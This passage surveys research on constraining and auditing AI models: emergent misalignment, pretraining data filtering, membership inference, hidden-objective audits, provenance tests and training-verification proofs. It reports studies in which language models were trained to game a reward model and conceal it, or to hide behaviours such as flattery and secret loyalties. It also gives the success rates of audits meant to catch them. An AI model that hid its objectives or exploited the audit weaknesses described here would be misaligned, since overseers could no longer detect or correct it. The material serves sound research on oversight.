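*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to the model's earlier training. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before any fine-tuning and that fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of harmful data draws on. When the researchers suppressed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model without fine-tuning, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What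 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. These results suggest that a small dataset can bring out something the model had already acquired in broad training.

In a comparison experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on nearly the same insecure code but presented it as material for a computer security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The stated purpose changed what these models learned only because it was part of the training text.

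It is still unclear how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Larger models were more likely to show it. The effect appeared once a model had nearly finished learning the task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. In 67% of cases tested with medical data, stopping early kept the training from making the model untruthful.

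The explanation is also disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews several possible explanations, including the argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges grade the same answers.

These experiments measure how a model tends to behave, and the models could presumably have produced harmful answers before this training. A developer who stops training early enough may keep a new behaviour close to its intended subject, but the model will still have the abilities it gained from broad pre-training.

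### Leaving data out

The results differ when developers withhold the data an ability depends on. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without documents about dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed any document with two or more blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

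The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering worked less well than the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. They found no loss in unrelated abilities.

The removal was also fairly durable. The filtered models were substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of further training on the withheld subjects, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with methods applied after training. Further training on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

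Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models, a goal closer to an ordinary purpose limit, such as a licence that allows any use except medical advice. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and removed individual medical tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two benchmarks of medical exam questions. Its performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in less related subjects.

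They also compared how well the models predicted medical text. The largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, although even the largest model was tiny compared with current commercial ones.

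Developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, left out many viral proteins, which made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

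Maiwald and colleagues then trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and compared their predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Filtering out viral proteins removed much of the benefit of scale for those proteins, as the researchers intended. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the rank correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gain was almost the same either way (0.232 and 0.231).

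But the loss was uneven across virus families. In the largest model, the average correlation for viral proteins fell by 0.124, mostly because of a single family, the only one for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. They trained each model only once and used a single architecture. They also measured prediction accuracy, which may not correspond to the ability to cause harm.

Fine-tuning a model on the kind of data that was filtered out of its training can restore some or most of the capability it lost. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest that controlling access to the models or to hazardous biological data may also be necessary. Such controls fall under dual-use rules.

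Filtering also does not stop a language model from using information in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their filtered models a relevant passage with each question. Filtering seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language, too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, whereas such tendencies do not depend on precise knowledge. Information about race in X-rays seems similarly hard to filter out, since it is present in nearly every image and in most parts of each one.

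Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Filtering is still attractive to outsiders because anyone who can query the model could test the result with a knowledge test, without seeing the training data. A near-chance score would be good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, unless the developer had trained it to fail, which is also a problem for tests of hidden objectives.

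*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related method that keeps an ability but makes it removable, by concentrating knowledge of the topic in a separate part of the model during training. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this training can yield two models, one with the ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. With filtering, a developer who wanted both would have to train twice.

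### Models built to resist retraining

Filtering is of no use for a model that already exists. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, instead tried to alter an existing model so that it would stay useful for one task and give no head start on another. They call this task blocking. Suppose someone has n examples of the blocked task and may fine-tune either the released model or an identical network with random weights. The head start is then

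gain(n) = best score from the released model − best score from random weights

If the gain is zero or negative, the released model saves that person nothing.

The method trains the model in two nested loops. The inner loop simulates someone fine-tuning the model for the blocked task. The outer loop then changes the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective, while also training the model to perform well on the permitted task. After many rounds, the weights should be a poor starting point for learning the blocked task, even though the model still does the permitted one well.

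Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The permitted task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. They first had to replace every pronoun with "they", because otherwise even a network with random weights learned the blocked task from ten examples. After task blocking, the model still identified professions well, but it was no better than random weights as a starting point for learning to identify gender, at any amount of data they tried. A simpler method, which removed information about gender without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect.

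This elegant result covers only one pair of tasks, and the developer has to know the blocked task in advance and collect data for it. The developers of the depression detector could perhaps block it from predicting resignations, but only if they had thought of that use and had the records to train against. O'Brien and colleagues report that modest further training consistently undid later methods for larger language models.

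### Declaration, objective, data and access

Song and Shmatikov conclude that learning cannot be a regulated purpose, because nobody can list everything a model has learned. They would rather have regulators control how people apply models. The filtering experiments suggest that their conclusion goes slightly too far, since a developer can sometimes show that knowledge of a particular subject is largely missing from a model. But the developer has to show it, and a declared purpose is not evidence either way because it does not change the weights.

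A regulator also cannot infer much about a model's abilities from its training objective. Training for diagnosis should make a model good at diagnosis, but it does not limit the other tasks its encoder can be used for. In the drug discovery case, the permitted and forbidden tasks required the same knowledge.

Choosing the training data works best when the forbidden ability depends on material that the permitted one doesn't need. For example, a model meant to answer history questions can do without medical facts. The depression detector is a much harder case because the recruiter wants the same ability as the hospital, and any filter that removed it would make the model useless for psychiatry. Leaving out employment records could make the model less useful for predicting resignations, but it could not stop the model from detecting depression in job applicants.

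The hospital would therefore have to limit access to the detector. If it offers only hosted access, and only to clinics, the recruiter can't run or retrain the model. For dual-use knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining access limits with filtering. A provider could leave the knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a database that the model may consult only when working for a trusted user.

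Access controls can fail, however. Meta released the weights of its Llama language model only to approved applicants, but Henderson and colleagues note that the weights leaked. If the detector's weights leaked in the same way, the hospital could no longer keep the detector from the recruiter.

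## Experiments on detecting training data and objectives in a finished model

If the hospital's recordings or weights do get out, an auditor may have nothing to examine except a suspected company's finished model. Researchers have built tests to infer from such a model which data its developer used, what objective the model pursues and whether it descends from another model. So far the tests for descent are the most reliable. The tests for whether a single item was in the training data are the weakest, although they are the ones a patient or an author would most want.

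### Testing for one item

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that training lowers a model's error on the examples it uses. For a language model, this error is called the loss, and it measures how badly the model predicts each next word of a text. The simplest test classifies a document as training data if its loss is low. But a nursery rhyme would probably have a low loss whether or not the developer had trained on it, and a page of serial numbers might have a high loss even if the developer had.

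A better test compares two explanations of the same loss. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, imagine a developer who has collected a document x and tosses a coin to decide whether to leave it in the training set. The tester then asks which outcome fits the finished model better:

Λ(x) = p(loss on x | trained with x) / p(loss on x | trained without x)

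To estimate the two probabilities, the tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and records each model's loss on the document. If the suspect model's loss is three times as common in the first group as in the second, Λ is 3. The tester classifies the document as part of the training data when Λ is above a threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The AUC measures how well a score separates the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

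### Results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia, a family of language models whose training data is public. None of the tests involved training new reference models. The AUC stayed below 0.6 on models of up to 12 billion weights for every kind of text except computer code, where the researchers suspect that their selection of non-members made the task easier. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no test with an AUC significantly above chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

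Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers train language models on enormous datasets and usually show them each document only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Documents also overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared in it, as did 41.0% of those in biomedical papers. It is unclear what it means to say that a developer did not train on an article if a third of its phrases were in the training data anyway.

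These tests might have failed because they used too little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models and running the full likelihood-ratio test with 128 reference models per target. The test beat chance, but its AUC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70 for models of 10 million to 1 billion weights under ordinary training conditions. In one experiment, half of the candidate documents were in the training data. Of the 1,000 documents that the test rated most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not, so more than a quarter of accusations against the developer over those documents would have been false.

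The most informative experiment is probably the one in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026), because it compares a model trained on known documents with a version trained without them. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 2 models together with the training data and the order in which the models saw it. Banaei and colleagues repeated one stage of training for a model with 1 billion weights, replacing small parts of the data with their own documents. They sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty and included one document from each pair, chosen at random. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had seen neither document in any pair.

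Training on a document once had a measurable effect. In 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, the inserted document gained more than its partner 85.4% of the time. But the gain varied so much between documents that the main test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. A real auditor would do worse, because the test requires an otherwise identical model for comparison, which no one has outside an experiment. Tests that used only the suspect model identified at most 1.6%, compared with 1% for guessing.

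The test works much better on text that is repeated in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 6% of scientific papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, though the figures for repeated papers each rest on only about a hundred pairs. Some kinds of text are also easier to detect. With a separate threshold for posts from a question-and-answer site, the test caught 52% of the posts in the training data.

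*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) gives weaker evidence that repetition makes training data detectable. Nik Khah counted how often sentences from six novels occurred in OLMo 2's training data, then tried to detect them from the model's loss alone. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with one to nine copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. Only the twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached 0.83. The two results are compatible, because Banaei and colleagues tested whole papers that the model had seen late in its training, and they had a near-identical model for comparison. An auditor with a short text and no such model would face the same conditions as Nik Khah.

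### What a positive result is worth

A positive result has to be read together with how likely the accusation was beforehand. If π is the probability before the test that the item was in the training data, then

P(member | positive) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 recordings and has reason to think that the company trained on 10% of them. With a true positive rate of 20%, the test reports 20 of the 100 members. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also reports 9 of the 900 others. A reported recording therefore has a 20 in 29 chance of being a member, or 69%. If the false positive rate is 5%, the test wrongly reports 45 recordings and the probability drops to 20 in 65, or 31%.

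| Probability before the test | TPR 20%, FPR 1% | TPR 20%, FPR 5% | TPR 3.8%, FPR 1% (as in Banaei and colleagues' main test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% | 79% |

A negative result is only weak evidence that a recording was not used in training. In the first version of the example, the test misses 80 members and clears 891 non-members, so a negative result lowers the probability that a recording was in the training data only from 10% to about 8%. A company could not use such a result to prove that it had kept to its declared purpose.

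The weight of a positive result depends as much on how likely misuse was beforehand as on the test. If a former employee has already reported that the company copied the archive, a positive result could be strong supporting evidence. But most positives may well be false if a regulator screens hundreds of companies without particular suspicion. Tests of this quality seem useful for deciding whom to inspect, but a poor basis for a fine.

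### Testing a whole collection

The hospital mostly wants to know whether the company used its archive, so it may not need to know about any one patient's recording. It can combine weak evidence from many recordings, an approach researchers call dataset inference. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a writer suspects that a developer trained on their books without permission. A trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement body, gets partial access to the model's internal numbers and runs the test for the writer.

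Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. They needed 14 pairs when the comparison model had seen the same data in a different order. They needed 87 when they used an easily available comparison model, the version that the institute had published before this stage of training. A hospital with thousands of recordings could meet any of these numbers, although the results are for text and might not carry over to speech.

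The test compares the suspect items with similar ones that the developer certainly did not use, but *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that data owners rarely set any aside. Even a slight difference between the two sets can produce false positives, and an owner could deliberately choose a mismatched set to incriminate an innocent developer. The paper proposes generating imitations of the suspect items for the comparison, but acknowledges that these may also differ from the real ones.

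### Why the false positive rate is in doubt

The calculations above assume the false positive rate is known, but Zhang and colleagues argue that no one can establish it for a commercial model. The rate is the probability that the test would report a document as training data if the developer had trained the same model without that document. To measure it, someone would have to retrain the model many times without the document. Outsiders know neither the full training set nor the training procedure, and even if they did, retraining would be prohibitively expensive.

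Testers therefore measure the rate on other documents, typically ones published after the developer finished collecting data. But newer documents differ in ways that have nothing to do with training, such as the events they mention. Duan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.72 when they used newer scientific papers as non-members, and 0.80 with even newer papers. No test had exceeded 0.56 with papers from the same collection as the training data. Nik Khah raised the AUC for the famous lines from 0.83 to 0.94 just by changing the control sentences. In both cases the model was the same and the test only appeared to improve.

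A tester could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling draws her hero's name from a hat. If a developer removed every page of her books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to a rejected name such as "Leo Osborne", because encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages often mention Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

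Banaei and colleagues' measurements suggest that a model gets much better at predicting a scientific paper just from having seen other scientific papers. Papers they never inserted into the training data became more predictable by 0.042 per token, while inserting a paper added a further 0.023. So a tester who compared the model with an earlier version, without also testing matched papers that were left out of training, would mostly be measuring whether the model had seen similar papers.

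*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) claims strict control over the share of false identifications, using a set of data that the model is known not to have seen. The statistics may be sound, but the guarantee depends on how well that set matches the suspect data, and Zhang and colleagues challenge the assumption that it does. Their argument shows that a developer can always answer a positive result by disputing the error rate, and that the accuser will have difficulty proving the developer wrong. It does not show that membership tests are usually wrong.

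### Marks planted in advance

The objection loses its force if the data holder made a random choice before releasing the data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news provider that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the provider measures the model's loss on the true number and on the other numbers it could have drawn, and ranks them. If there are N possible numbers and the provider reports a match only when the true one is among the k with the lowest loss, then

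false positive rate ≤ k / N

If the developer never used the article, the number had no influence on the model, so the model's ranking of the N numbers doesn't depend on which one was drawn. The chance that the drawn number ranks in the top k is then at most k in N. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the drawn number must rank in the top 1%. The test works without retraining the model or knowing anything about the training set.

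This guarantees few false accusations, but the test may still miss most real breaches. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented passages in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They could detect the passages reliably, with an AUC of 0.75, only when the passages were long and repeated many times. But developers routinely remove duplicate text, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses how this could delete such traps by accident. It proposes traps whose copies differ slightly from one another.

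Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A data owner can watermark text by using a secret random key to favour certain words, then check whether the suspect model favours them too. They cite research that could detect the watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it. The owner can also try to make the model output a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Several copyright plaintiffs have brought this kind of evidence. But most training data never comes out this way. Hayes and colleagues calculated that extracting even the easiest of their 713 correctly identified documents with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

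The hospital could make the random choice when it releases the recordings, by sorting similar ones into pairs and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to release and which to lock away. This copies the design of Banaei and colleagues' experiment, and the Harry Potter problem hardly arises because no one reviews or quotes a confidential recording. But the hospital would have to do this before the first release, and it would need at least the model's confidence scores for each voice. It would also withhold half of the paired recordings from honest researchers.

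### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditor might also ask what objective the model learned in training. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find this out. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model queries, did not find it.

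The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret. One technique used in the exercise was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. The result supports giving auditors more access, but there were only four teams, and one might have failed because it was unlucky or less skilled.

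Later work replaced the teams with software so researchers could repeat the exercise many times. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Each model was also trained not to admit its behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat access, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

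Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best query-only tools, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%. They helped mainly with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, and those models were easier to audit in general. Access to the weights therefore helps little unless the investigator can use it well, which a stronger agent might have done. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports 96% accuracy in detecting concealed behaviour of the kind that Marks and colleagues studied, by fine-tuning an additional "honest persona" that has access to the model's internal states. An auditor can use this method only with permission to train the model further.

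Some of the failures may also be due to the benchmark, since investigators cannot be expected to find a behaviour that a model hardly shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have.

Tests for hidden goals also produce false positives. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave an automated auditor answers from an ordinary language model with no planted goal. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a hidden goal, the auditor reached the correct conclusion, that there was none, in only 8% of trials. It usually reported that the model's goal was to maximise user engagement. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time.

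*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) found a similar pattern in systems closer to the depression detector. The researchers planted flaws in the outputs of 32 models trained on patient data and let a language model query them. The language model found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported did not hold up when the researchers checked them. Such an auditor is good at producing leads, but someone with more access has to check them.

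Even a perfect audit of this kind would only partly answer the question about purpose, because it would detect the model's tendencies, while the declared purpose concerns what the developer meant to do with the model. The depression detector has no secret objective, so an auditor could not find the recruiter's intentions in its weights.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access:

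- black-box access, where the auditor can send inputs and see the outputs
- grey-box access, which adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to each word
- white-box access to the weights and internal activity, with the ability to fine-tune the model
- outside-the-box access to the training data, code, documentation, internal test results and details of how people use the system

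They argue that queries alone are insufficient because no auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. Queries also do not show which part of a system is responsible for its answers. For instance, a model with a filter that blocks certain answers can look from outside like a model that lacks the knowledge.

Fine-tuning is the most useful part of white-box access for checking purpose limits. An auditor who saw only the outputs of Song and Shmatikov's classifiers would have missed most of what the classifiers had learned. With the depression detector's weights, an auditor could train a new final layer on employment records and measure how useful the model would be to a recruiter. But only outside-the-box access provides direct evidence about the declared purpose, because the contracts, data sources and customer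 list are outside the model.

Access to a model's internals can improve an audit more than additional data does. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested this on detecting lies by language models. A detector given only the model's outputs reached an AUC of 0.90 when trained on 3,000 conversations. A detector also given a single internal layer reached 0.92 with just 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers helped little on average, so an auditor may not need full access to the model.

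Query access is still much better than none. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives the auditor evidence about the system itself and not only the developer's description.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the auditor suspects that a recruitment company reused the hospital's model by fine-tuning its weights, the auditor doesn't need a test for training data to show it, because the two models should still resemble each other.

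Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only queries to test whether a suspect model was derived from an alleged parent. They give both models the same random sentence openings, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and count how often the next word is the same. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so they measure how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated control models too. They report descent only if the suspect agrees with the alleged parent significantly more often than with every control.

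On two collections totalling over 600 public models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. That is far better than any membership test for a single document. But the 90% to 95% figure depends on how common real descendants are among the models tested, so it would be lower in a market where few companies had copied anything. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that models trained on similar data may agree by coincidence, and that heavy further training can make a real descendant hard to recognise.

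*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no control models. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning. To test whether a suspect model derives from theirs, developers can therefore check whether it predicts their later training examples better than their earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an independent model could show this correlation only by chance, and the test gives the exact probability of that. Inserting random numbers into news articles relies on the same reasoning, but here the developer has usually made the random choice already, by shuffling the data.

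For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, this probability was around one in a hundred million or less. The test requires the developer to have kept a record of the order of its training data. If the developer cannot query the suspect model, a variant of the test can work from a few hundred tokens of the model's output, but the developer then has to repeat the last part of the original training several times.

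A company can also copy a model without its weights by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. In a small preliminary study, *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for a watermark that a distilled model picks up from the original. The tester scores the suspect model against the real secret key and against many random decoy keys. With 999 decoys, the smallest false positive rate the tester can certify is one in a thousand.

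All of these experiments used language models, which produce a lot of output for an auditor to compare. The depression detector returns only one score per voice, so a test would probably need many more queries. If the company has built the detector into a larger program, as in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's insurance example, the auditor may not be able to query it separately.

### What a drift audit could consist of

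An auditor could combine these tests into a periodic check for purpose drift. At release, the developer would deposit a baseline with the auditor, consisting of a copy of the weights, the declared purpose, the model's scores on a set of capability tests and its answers to a fixed set of inputs. The capability tests should cover foreseeable unwelcome uses as well as the declared one. For the depression detector, they might include predicting which employees will resign.

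| Part of the audit | Purpose drift it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated capability tests | Data reuse, or further training for a new task, that gives the model a new ability | A new use of an unchanged model |
| Comparison of versions | Undeclared retraining or replacement of the model | The reason for the change, and any new use of an unchanged model |
| Tests for planted or held-back data | Data reuse by another company | Data released before anyone planted marks, and model reuse |
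| Descent tests on other companies' models | Model reuse after a sale or leak, including after fine-tuning | Models the auditor cannot query, and data reuse from scratch |
| Logs of use | Model reuse through hosted access | Copies that run elsewhere |

The auditor would repeat the capability tests after each update. If the detector suddenly became much better at predicting resignations, the developer would have to explain which data it had added. But if the auditor ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering each test's rate to 1% would reduce this to 18%, but the tests would then miss smaller changes.

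To compare versions, the auditor would query the running service and check its answers against those of the deposited copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes such a test for language models, designed to detect any observable difference, whether from fine-tuning, compressing the model to save money or swapping it for another. Many such changes are innocent, so the auditor would treat a detected difference as a reason to ask questions. The developer could avoid most of these questions by declaring its updates in advance.

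None of these comparisons would detect the simplest kind of drift, in which a clinic with legitimate access starts to screen job applicants with the same unchanged detector. Usage logs might reveal it if, for example, an account sent 400 voices in one morning, all answering the same interview question, which would be unusual for a psychiatric ward. The logs would have to record enough to reveal this without becoming a second archive of sensitive recordings. They could perhaps keep the time, account and stated reason for each query but not the voice, although the auditor could then no longer hear the interview question. If the host is under suspicion, the auditor would need a more independent record than the host's own logs. Checking a developer's claims about how it trained the model would likewise require a more independent record than the developer's own.

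## Systems that record or prove how a model was trained

A developer can make a more independent record by logging the details during training in a form it cannot change later. With the best current methods, a verifier can confirm that specific data and code produced a given set of weights, although demonstrations so far involve small models or very short runs. The verifier cannot tell from this whether the developer also trained other models, or what it intended this one for.

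### Re-running parts of the training

Most of these methods use cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and no one knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset has therefore committed to that dataset without revealing it. A verifier who later receives the data can recompute the hash and check whether the data has changed.

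*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) introduced a record of training that others can check. The record would let developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else stole, and let customers check training they had outsourced. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, at intervals during training. A verifier can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the saved copy. Researchers later found ways to forge such records with little computation, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

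Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on a harder problem. They imagine a developer who has trained a model on forbidden data and wants to pass it off as the product of an innocent dataset. Their protocol works like this:

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes, together with a random number, into a single seed.
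2. A public program uses the seed to generate the model's starting weights and the order in which the model will see the data.
3. The developer trains the model in that order and saves checkpoints.
4. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, and recomputes the seed.
5. For each segment, meaning the training between two checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the model became unusually good at predicting that segment's data.
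6. The verifier re-runs any suspicious segments, and some others chosen at random.

The seed makes forgery difficult because changing even one bit of the data changes both the starting weights and the order. A cheating developer has no known way to work backwards from the finished weights to innocent data that would have produced them. The test in step 5, like Kuditipudi and colleagues' descent test, relies on the fact that a model predicts recent training examples best. Testing 1% of the data was enough to see this effect, so the new checks needed only 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried the checks on a model with 124 million weights that they trained themselves, and on public models with up to 1 billion.

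Re-running costs extra. It also never reproduces the weights exactly, because the hardware adds a little noise, so the verifier has to allow for some error:

error = distance between re-run and reported weights / distance the weights moved during the segment

The tests exposed records spliced together from two training runs and records with invented checkpoints. Undeclared extra data is harder to find because the verifier cannot test for data it does not know about. Re-running a segment did reveal when 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% computer code, had been added, but the verifier first has to pick the right segment.

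Suppose 5% of the segments in a long run are false and the verifier re-runs 50 at random. If re-running always exposes a false segment, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

But if the run has 1,000 segments and the developer put the hospital's recordings into only one, a verifier who checks 50 segments has a 5% chance of checking that one. A verifier can also look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape all their tests, so they say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. A recruitment company that mixed a few hundred patients' recordings into a large archive of interviews might well go undetected.

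The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first publishes a hash that covers all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. The choice of segments depends on a number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The developer can then delete the segments that were not chosen, which saves a lot of storage.

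Researchers have also applied the method to larger models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test in which a verifier checked randomly drawn steps from the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights. The training took 363 seconds and the check about 145 seconds, which is a high proportion, but the run was very short. For a given share of false segments, the number a verifier needs to sample hardly grows with the length of the run, so checking a longer run should take a smaller fraction of the training time.

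*OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, removes the noise that rounding adds to training. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Gensyn fixed the order throughout the training of a model with 1 billion weights, so anyone can replay any single step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. Many independent auditors could therefore share the work of checking the whole run, without allowing a margin of error that could hide cheating. But Gensyn published the entire dataset, which a hospital could not do with its patients' recordings.

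Choi and colleagues' verifier likewise has to see the data, weights and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. This check may be enough for one hospital and one regulator, if they can agree on a data centre.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer can use one to prove that a particular training procedure, run on a dataset with a particular hash, produced weights with a particular hash, without showing the verifier the data or the weights.

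To construct the proof, the developer expresses the calculations as equations between polynomials. In the simplest case, two different polynomials of degree at most d have the same value at no more than d points. If the verifier picks a point at random from a set F, then

chance of accepting a false equation ≤ d / |F|

where |F| is the number of points in the set. The set is so large that this chance is negligible. Further cryptography stops the developer from changing the polynomials after seeing the point, and hides everything else about them.

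Such proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved one step of LoRA fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion weights. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Each proof covered a single training example and took between 122 and 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the numbers involved. Checking it took less than 4 seconds. For the slowest model, producing a proof took over 13 minutes per step in total, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about three months on the single graphics processor used in the tests.

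Ordinary training is harder to prove because it changes all the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. They consider proving the full training of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

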